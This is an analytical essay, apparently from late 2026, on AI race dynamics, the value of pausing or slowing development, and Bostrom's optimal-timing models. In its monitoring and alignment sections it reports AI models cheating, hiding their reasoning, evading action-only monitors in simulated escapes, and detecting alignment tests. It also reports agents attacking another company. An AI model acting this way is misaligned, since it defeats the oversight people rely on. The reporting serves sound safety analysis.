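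A philosophy teacher makes the point with simpler sums in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. A side that builds it alone gains W if it goes well, but loses D, along with everybody else, if it does not. With a probability p of doom, building alone is worse than mutual restraint if pD is greater than (1 − p)W, or

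p > W/(W + D).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, p only has to exceed 10 percent. If they are equally large, it has to exceed 50 percent. A reader objected that leaders may value winning very highly, since someone who expects superintelligence to save them from dying of old age would gain a lot by getting it soon. But Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that major actors, especially powerful nations, tend to overestimate what they would gain from winning and underestimate the risks. If so, some of them may think they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they are in a stag hunt.

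The amount of money at stake matters just as much in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Their figures for a, b and r are ten times those in the example above. If the unit of time is a year, the cutoffs become hazards of 0.5 and 1, which mean a 39 or 63 percent chance of disaster within a year of crossing the threshold. Firms whose profits are growing that fast would restrain themselves only in extreme danger. The model is therefore most reassuring about a mature industry with moderate growth, unlike AI in 2026.

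Firms that follow the pacing plan still race if safety starts too far behind capability, because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up. In the example with an 8 percent hazard, this happens once capability is more than about six months of full-speed progress beyond the threshold, a gap that would take a pause of about a year to close. People who think AI capability is already far ahead of safety therefore have little reason to expect this kind of restraint.

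### What rivals cannot see

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and rivals may not know how capable those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L, during which a firm can't see its rival's latest progress. A firm that secretly races for that long gets ahead by (1 − g)L, and it keeps the lead even if its rival then goes as fast as it can. A longer lag means a larger lead, and so a stronger incentive to cheat.

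Putting the example's figures into their formula shows how much secrecy restraint can survive:

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of joint racing (pacing is worth 4) | Equilibrium if each firm sees the other at once | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.3 | Racing only | None |
| 6% a year | 3.8 | Racing or pacing | About 10 months |
| 8% a year | 3.6 | Racing or pacing | About 3.5 years |
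| 12% a year | 3.1 | Pacing only | Any |

When the danger is barely high enough to justify restraint, a lag of a few months can make restraint fail. At a danger of 5.2 percent, the limit on the lag is about two months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, could shorten the lag by tracking what companies have built but not yet released. This version of their model uses a looser definition of equilibrium, under which joint racing is always possible too, so transparency makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

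This version assumes that hidden models cause no danger until the firm deploys them. That looks wrong, because the main cause of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. If the danger starts as soon as the model runs, a cheating firm takes on risk before it earns anything, so cheating is somewhat less attractive than the table implies. Cheating is also worse for everyone else, because it exposes them to a danger they do not know about.

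Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, assumes that stopping is permanent and that the only danger is step hazard, which comes from pushing the frontier forward. If each firm can observe the other perfectly and knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and will then prefer to stop as well. The argument extends to more than two firms. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both firms may race forever, which makes eventual disaster certain. If news travels somewhat faster, they do stop, but later than they should, because each would rather the other stopped first.

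Trust matters as much as visibility. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is weak, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels, both outcomes are possible, and better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped may wait for the news instead of stopping first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is very fast.

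This describes fairly well the awkward position AI companies were in during the autumn of 2026. Several chief executives had spoken in favour of slowing down together, which should raise trust, but Zuckerberg had rejected the need for a joint plan. If everyone believes that one competitor will never stop, the arrangement can fail even if all the others are sincere.

### People and language models in the same race

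Experiments can test whether players in a race respond to a rival's restraint with their own, although only with small stakes. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, pairs of people chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. In each round, two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever had advanced further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The chance that a winner would lose everything rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

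Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. Pairs in the two riskier groups therefore had much to gain from mutual restraint. But that restraint was fragile, because a player who made a single unsafe move against a rival who made none would win the whole prize, with only a 7 or 10 percent chance of losing it.

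Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the others. The experimenters added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players had behaved, so the gap is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. Even when both players stood to gain a lot from restraint, people still chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

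Players tended to match each other's choices, which is the most encouraging result for restraint. The odds of an unsafe choice were about twice as high if the rival had just made one, so players were more likely to be safe after a rival had been safe. This resembles the response that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the experimenters point out that it is only a correlation, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

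The evidence in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's opening move. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. It would be rash to base policy for lagging AI companies on this result.

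In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for its Claude Opus 5, and 56 percent for people. People also varied more. When the researchers sorted all the players' records into eleven typical patterns of play, every pattern appeared among the humans, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

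These figures are weak evidence of how cautious the models would be in real work. Describing the company's executive as more or less fond of risk changed a model's share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, by contrast, a gambling task before the race did not predict how often they played unsafe. The models also may not have understood the game well. The detailed test of comprehension covered only a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Still, the comparison shows that the same incentives can produce very different races depending on who is playing.

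### When penalties help, and when they suppress useful work

Han has also spent years on evolutionary models, in which developers copy whoever is earning more rather than calculate the best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers work s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything.

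Consider a short race of W rounds for a prize B so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, so each makes B/2W per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner, so each can expect (1 − p)sB/2W. Developers as a group are better off being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if it earns more on average against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer gets B/2W against another safe one and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival, for (1 − p)sB/W, and splits it with an unsafe one, for (1 − p)sB/2W. Adding these up gives a stricter condition:

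p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers learn to be safe without a regulator. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all be better off working safely but come to work unsafely, so penalties help. Below 33 percent, penalties do harm because they slow down work whose rewards outweigh its risks. In a very long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, Han and colleagues find conditions in which developers would do better to be less cautious.

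The reasoning is sound for setbacks such as a failed product or a lost investment, but not for catastrophes. Social welfare in this model means the developers' average earnings. The results stay the same if the setback is spread among all the racers, but the model leaves out everyone outside the race. Nobody would accept a 30 percent chance of mass death in exchange for higher expected profits for developers. The model is still a useful warning about the ordinary risks that make up most of AI regulation, where a penalty that ignores how dangerous the work is can easily do more harm than good.

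Later work by the same group looks for ways around this problem. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) compare penalties with rewards in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. According to a summary in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, punishment can slow down unsafe developers but can also reduce innovation, while rewards can speed up safe developers without making them less safe. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers can sign a binding promise to be safe, and only those who break it are penalised. In every version of the short race that the group tried, this worked better than punishing all risk-taking, probably because developers sign when mutual safety is worth having and otherwise carry on unhindered. The restraint still depends on some force, since someone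 has to catch and punish developers who break their promise.

A few influential companies might also affect how safely the rest work. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulate races in which some developers have many more connections than others. Unsafe work is much less common in these races than when developers are equally connected, and a regulator may be able to influence everyone by focusing on a small minority. However, the simulations have between 100 and about 1,000 developers, so they apply more naturally to the wider AI industry than to the handful of companies at the frontier.

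### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei has long relied on something similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, explains why he thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and outsiders can use its public risk analyses to help judge the whole industry. Above all, good practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices.

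Amodei's main example comes from recruiting. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

The idea is plausible. In a recent example, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Amodei made the same promise. Fudenberg and Koh's model also suggests that if published safety techniques make the safety threshold rise faster, rivals can sustain pacing at a lower level of danger, a benefit Amodei does not mention.

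Media pressure has limits. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) describes simulations in which unsafe developers lose users because of bad publicity. In some simulations, developers learned to be safe, but not when the reporting was unreliable, or when following the news or making products safe cost too much. Reporters can hardly cover a danger inside a company if they do not know it exists.

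Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this concession undermines most of the argument. He thinks Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and since he considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", he does not think the trade-off is worthwhile. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

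Neither of them has figures for how much safer or faster Anthropic has made its competitors. Gan's model does show how a new lab could do harm. If the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs, each extra lab makes the others race harder. A careful newcomer would then do good overall only if it improved everyone's safety enough to outweigh that effect. Anthropic may have done so, but the recruiting stories are not enough to show it.

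The practices that spread most easily are probably those that require little sacrifice. Admitting evaluators is inconvenient, but it does not make a company fall behind its rivals, whereas slowing down might. Amodei seems to have reached much the same conclusion about speed. He still believes in the race to the top, but his November essay also calls for laws that would limit how fast companies can go.

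## What extra time could buy, and how much risk it could remove

The speed limit Amodei wants is worth having only if developers can use the extra time to make AI safer. He doubted this in 2023, when models could barely act coherently in the world, and he compares slowing down then to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026, he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He therefore expects a lot from an extra year or two, provided researchers use it to advance alignment.

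*Alignment research* is the effort to make models reliably pursue what their developers intend. Much of it is trial and error. Researchers find a bad habit in a model, change the training, and check whether the habit has gone or has only become harder to see. Christiano (2026) explains in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that this check matters because models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A developer in a hurry may have to start training its next model before it knows whether the last fix worked.

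Security work also takes time, but its results are easier to count. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, although the count does not show how many mattered. Outside the companies, people could use extra time to prepare protective equipment against the engineered viruses that Fist and Khan fear. Amodei says the public also needs time to decide how it wants AI to be used.

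### An estimate of the gain

Gan's 18-month takeoff and 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also estimated how much a *safety-case* regime could reduce the risk. Under such a regime, a company has to argue from evidence that the risk from its system is below a stated limit. The forecasters think the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

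Both figures are judgments, and other people's judgments of the starting risk vary widely. Gan notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, also gives 75 percent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, while the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Christiano puts the risk at roughly 50 percent if AI is built as fast and as easily as possible.

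The proportional reduction in hazard may be more useful than the percentages. If the risk falls from 75 to 40 percent, the hazard summed over the takeoff falls by 63 percent, from 1.39 to 0.51. The same proportional cut in hazard would lower a starting risk of 25 percent to about 10 percent.

Gan turns the estimate into a rate of learning. In Gan's model, the hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × exp(−S),

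where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Researchers add 0.086 to S each month, so after a year S is 1.03 higher and every later hazard is multiplied by exp(−1.03), or about 0.36. Suppose all capability research stops for a year at the start of the takeoff, and compute stops growing too. The hazard still ahead falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The models that already exist add about 0.02 during the year, which brings the total to 0.51 and the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

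Gan chose the learning rate to produce the estimate, so the calculation does not independently support it. Gan also assumes that a safety-case regime is worth exactly as much as a one-year pause, which the forecasters did not say. If researchers learned a quarter more slowly, the risk would be 86 percent at full speed and 60 percent with the pause. If they learned a quarter faster, it would be 63 and 25 percent. These figures mainly show how sensitive the result is to the learning rate, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from future models.

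### When waiting adds danger

Slower progress gives researchers more time to learn, but it also exposes people to already dangerous models for longer. In Gan's baseline race, an extra month of delay lowers the summed hazard by 10.8 percentage points through added knowledge and raises it by 2.6 points through longer exposure. If the takeoff lasts 9 months instead of 18, with the same total danger, the exposure from an extra month adds 6.4 points, which makes waiting much less attractive. If researchers learn nothing from waiting, any delay raises the risk because it only adds exposure.

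The timing of a pause matters as well. Gan's equations imply a simple test for a full stop during which compute does not grow. It lowers the total risk if

0.086 × (summed hazard still ahead) > (current state hazard per month).

At the start of the takeoff, the left side is 12 percent and the right side 0.2 percent, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. Halfway up the capability scale, which the companies reach after 15 months, the figures are 9 and 5 percent. A year's pause at that point would lower the overall risk from 75 to 67 percent, a much smaller reduction than the same pause would bring at the start. The two sides are equal by about month 16. Nine tenths of the way up the scale, about ten days before the end, the figures are 2.6 and 37 percent, and a one-month pause would raise the overall risk to 82 percent.

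The harm from pausing late depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because an AI that surpasses human scientists and is still under control can help align its successors. A company that pauses just before that point keeps its most dangerous models running and delays that help. If the danger continued after the takeoff, there would be much less reason to rush to complete it. A company could also remove most of the risk during a pause by shutting down its most capable models.

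*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a more general argument for speed, covering technology as a whole rather than AI alone. If each level of technology has its own annual hazard, a civilisation that advances twice as fast spends half as long at each level and accumulates half the hazard there. Growth also makes people richer, so a little more consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, and they give up more consumption for safety. If policy responds well, the hazard rises at first but later falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

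Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually, since otherwise catastrophe is only a matter of time at any speed. It also requires most of the danger to be state hazard. If each step carries a fixed danger, speed doesn't change the danger from those steps, and if rushed steps are more dangerous than careful ones, speed increases it. They accept that bad enough policy, or enough danger from acceleration itself, would overturn their conclusion.

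The main difference between the two models is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume spending resources on safety makes society safer immediately, whereas Gan assumes researchers have to learn how to make AI safe, which takes time. Gan's assumption looks more realistic for AI in 2026, because frontier developers have plenty of money but still do not know how to stop their models from cheating. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument would be stronger if researchers worked out reliable methods and the remaining problem was getting companies to pay for them.

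### What piles up during a pause

A pause may also lead to a jump in capability when it ends, because companies can keep buying chips and collecting research ideas while they wait, then use them all at once. Gan's model includes the chips but not the ideas. In the model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the effective amount of research every year, so after a year's pause research would restart at twice its original speed.

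Gan does not report what this would do to a pause at the start of the takeoff, but it is possible to calculate it from the equations:

| Length of pause at the start | Risk if compute stands still | Risk if compute keeps growing | Actual delay to the end of the takeoff if compute keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | None |
| 6 months | 57% | 64% | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 40% | 52% | 5 months |
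| 2 years | 18% | 28% | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 8% | 14% | 22 months |

A one-year pause therefore postpones the end of the takeoff by only five months and loses about a third of its benefit. Companies would have to stop for almost two years to gain the extra year that Amodei hopes for. After a three-year pause, they would complete the takeoff in less than four months.

The real effect could be larger or smaller. Gan counts the same step hazard for a given gain in capability however quickly it comes, so the figures leave out any extra danger from having less time to notice a problem and respond. They also rest on the assumption that safety researchers learn no faster with more compute, which is probably too pessimistic. The objection weakens the case for a pause, but a pause at the start still lowers the risk in every row. The objection also suggests that a slowdown should cover research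 and compute as well as the training of new models.

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks shows how little a narrow delay can achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think the true delay is slightly longer. The effect is small because research continued, and the training run, when it starts, can presumably use whatever Anthropic's researchers discovered in the meantime. By Gan's figures, three days of delay would lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe by about a fifth of a percentage point.

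A delay applied to every new model gains more time. The forecasters estimate that if Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new model for capability research, throughout the takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that waiting 60 days each time would delay superintelligence by about four months. The gain is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not buy the extra year or two that he considers valuable. Their calculation also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the two results should not count as independent evidence.

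Anthropic's delay may still have done more for safety than postpone dangerous capabilities by an estimated two or three days. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The estimate doesn't include what those people might achieve.

### Whether safety work is keeping up

If capabilities are speeding up, safety researchers have less time to study each generation of models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on the pace. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had been rising since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence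 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's own overall judgment was about twice the earlier pace, but possibly 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Its evaluators saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them as saying that they changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more information.

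Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the doubling may also apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Messier work could be improving more slowly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and it is a poor guide to the pace of research because capabilities advanced only about twice as fast. Outsiders can check the benchmark argument better than the overall conclusion because of Anthropic's redactions.

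METR set out to measure capabilities, so its work doesn't show whether Anthropic's safety research has sped up too, though it might have. Fist and Khan describe an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. If AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, safety research need not fall behind as the pace increases. But one project is weak evidence for that, and AI is already strong at projects like this one, which have a clear score.

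The evidence on monitoring is more worrying. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been tracking how well this works in pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

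AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to trust.

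This is evidence against the assumption in Gan's model that what researchers learn now will keep protecting people from later, stronger AI systems. Skill at reading an AI system's written reasoning is less useful if later systems reason without writing it down. If only half of what researchers learned during a one-year pause carried over to later systems, the pause would lower the risk to about 57 percent instead of 40.

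AISI's findings are a reason to slow down, because researchers need time to develop other methods before the present ones stop working. They are also a reason not to rely on a pause alone, because developers who spend the time on training methods that hide more of a model's reasoning could end up with less oversight than they had at the start. According to Mathur, Anthropic plans to check how significant algorithmic advances affect monitoring before using them in training.

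### Learning from models that do not exist yet

Amodei's argument about 2023 can also be used against slowing down now. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about those of 2026, the models of 2026 may be too weak for them to learn about superintelligence. On this view, the slowdown should wait until researchers have models strong enough to learn from.

This is partly true, but current models already cheat, cooperate against instructions and hide what they are doing, which are some of the behaviours people fear in more capable models. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main thing missing was agents that saw people as obstacles and wanted full control. Until researchers can prevent the milder behaviour, they have plenty to work on without a more dangerous example.

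Gan's figures also show the risk of waiting for models that researchers can learn more from. A pause near the end of the takeoff could teach researchers more each month, but the models they study might cause a catastrophe during the pause. The best time for a slowdown is therefore probably after models begin to show the relevant faults and well before they could do irreversible damage. By that standard, 2026 looks much better than 2023. It may also be better than 2028, depending on how fast capabilities grow in between.

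Developers might also waste the extra time, because competition gives them reasons to spend a pause improving products or preparing for the next race. In Gan's model, about half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest depends on how much compute goes to safety, with diminishing returns. The overall risk in the model is about 57 percent if companies give safety research none of their compute during a one-year pause, 40 percent if they give it the 5 percent that Gan assumes, and about 27 percent if they give it 20 percent. A law that slowed development without requiring more safety work could therefore lose much of the possible benefit.

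### How much time would be enough

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how long the slowdown has to be. Lifland thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. On this view, making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the United States' lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

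The two positions are closer than they seem. Amodei claims that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and Gan's figures support this if the risk is high to begin with. If compute keeps growing, a two-year pause delays the end of the takeoff by about a year and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 28 percent. But 28 percent is still far too high to call the technology safe. For a pause of that length to make it safe, the starting risk would have to be lower, or learning faster, than Gan assumes.

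Christiano argues for slowing down now so that companies and governments can build the security, governance and risk management they would need to slow down more sharply later. That preparation seems more achievable in a year than solving alignment, which his case does not require. Companies and governments would only have to be better able to detect danger and stop than they were in July 2026, when OpenAI took several days to notice that its agents were attacking another company.

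## What delay costs, and how to weigh it against catastrophe

A slowdown would postpone any benefits of more capable AI. If these include cures for fatal diseases, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during the slowdown, and anyone arguing for delay has to take those deaths into account.

### Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped write *Racing to the Precipice*, spent much of his career warning about human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) shocked some who knew his work by arguing that people alive today might do best to accept a large risk of extinction.

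Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who will certainly die without it. The operation may kill the patient, but success would bring many more years in better health. He prefers this analogy to the one critics often use, Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

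In his simplest model, the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that it kills everybody at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

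which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom told readers that the 97 percent figure is only the level of risk at which launching advanced AI stops raising life expectancy, and he does not call that risk acceptable. The simple model counts a person's thousandth year of life as much as their next one, and leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

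His next model includes that option. While people wait, a share m₀ of them die each year, and safety work shrinks the risk at a rate s. After a successful launch, the death rate is m₁. Waiting longer is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

Bostrom sets m₀, the annual risk of death, at 2.5 percent to match a life expectancy of 40 years. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk of catastrophe each year, the rate of safety progress, s, is 0.105, and people should launch once the risk falls to about 19 percent. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and more than nine years if it starts at 50 percent.

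An early launch is best when safety research is either very fast, because the wait is short, or very slow, because waiting gains little. The longest waits are best when the initial risk is high and research makes slow but real progress. Gan assumes much faster learning than 10 percent a year. With that learning rate and a 75 percent starting risk, Bostrom's model gives a best wait of roughly four years, longer than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Bostrom's model therefore favours haste less than its reputation suggests.

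*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds more realistic preferences in its later models. People may care less about distant years, which usually makes waiting more attractive because most of the promised 1,400 years are distant. They may also expect life after superintelligence to be much better as well as longer, which makes them more eager to start. If they value each additional year less than the one before, they become more cautious. With a 20 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best wait ranges from zero to about two and a half years, depending on these preferences.

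### Hurrying to capability, then pausing

Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after the system exists, then at 25 percent for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years, which would reduce it to about 10 percent.

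If people could choose how soon to reach superintelligence, they would often do better to hurry. Bostrom considers a scenario in which superintelligence is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by only 5 percent a year until then. He finds that even people facing a 50 percent risk should skip the five years if they can, then pause for 1.3 years.

The advice depends on whether an undeployed system is safe to keep. In most of Bostrom's models, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. But the Hugging Face attack did not require a launch, and in Gan's model undeployed models make a late pause harmful. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once AI is nearly capable enough. If the ordinary death rate doubles at that point, the best pause in the first scenario falls from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

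If an AI system can be dangerous before it is deployed, pausing between building and deploying it is not safe, and it makes more sense to slow down earlier, during development. Bostrom's point that researchers learn more from the real system still holds, so the best policy may be to slow down at several stages and reserve some time for the last one.

He also favours basing the launch decision on test results instead of on a fixed schedule. Developers would launch soon if a system kept passing its safety tests, and wait if it kept failing. This is sensible as long as the tests are informative, which is harder to ensure when models can often detect that they are being tested.

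### A break-even calculation

We can simplify the argument by asking how much a year's delay must lower the risk of catastrophe to justify the lives lost by waiting. The calculation below uses Bostrom's assumption that success would let everyone alive at the time live far longer, but the calculation itself is not his.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 20 percent. If superintelligence arrives now, each person has an 80 percent chance of reaching the longer life. If it arrives in a year, 99.2 percent of people will still be alive, so the chance of success has to rise to 0.80/0.992, or 80.65 percent, to leave the average person as well off. A year's delay therefore benefits existing people on average if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.65 percentage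 points.

| Starting risk | Reduction a year's delay must bring if 0.8% of people die each year | Reduction needed at Bostrom's 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 points | More than the whole risk |
| 5% | 0.77 points | 2.4 points |
| 20% | 0.65 points | 2.1 points |
| 50% | 0.40 points | 1.3 points |
| 75% | 0.20 points | 0.6 points |

For people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if the safety work done in that year removes at least four fifths of the risk, so they have a good reason to oppose it. At 20 percent, the work has to remove only a thirtieth of the risk. At 75 percent, the required reduction is tiny compared with the 23 to 35 percentage points that an early one-year pause removes in Gan's model. The delay would still be worthwhile if those figures were ten times too high, but not if researchers learned nothing during it.

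The death rate makes a surprisingly large difference. Bostrom's 2.5 percent produces the right life expectancy, but it spreads deaths evenly over time. In reality, most people alive today are far from old, so deaths in the next few years will be much rarer than he assumes. For short delays, 0.8 percent is the better figure. Putting it into his equations changes the best wait considerably:

| Assumptions, with a 20% risk falling by 10% a year | Best wait at 2.5% deaths a year | Best wait at 0.8% |
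|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 11 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 13 years |
| Same discount, and life after AI twice as good | None | 2.2 years |

The waits of 11 and 13 years are slightly too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Still, replacing one convenient assumption changes the conclusion from launching almost immediately to waiting about a decade.

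### Future people, consent and unequal gains

Bostrom counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. He argued in earlier work that when we also count the people who would live later if humanity survived, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Counting future people sharply lowers the risk reduction needed to justify delay. Suppose extinction would be ten times as bad as the loss of everyone alive today, because it would also prevent all later generations. At a 20 percent risk, a year's delay would then need to remove only about 0.06 percentage points of risk to break even. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tried a milder assumption, that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent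 a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and could still expect about 1,000 years of life.

As evidence that people may not care much about the distant future, another reader pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not see extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. People can still want their children to outlive them, or humanity to continue, without being devoted to distant generations. Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that Bostrom's calculation leaves out such wishes even when existing people hold them. Bostrom replied that he was working out one part of a larger moral view, not the view he would endorse overall, and in his paper he explicitly declines to recommend a policy.

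In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that few people would accept a substantial risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. People can't opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. Häggström wants the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk on everyone's behalf.

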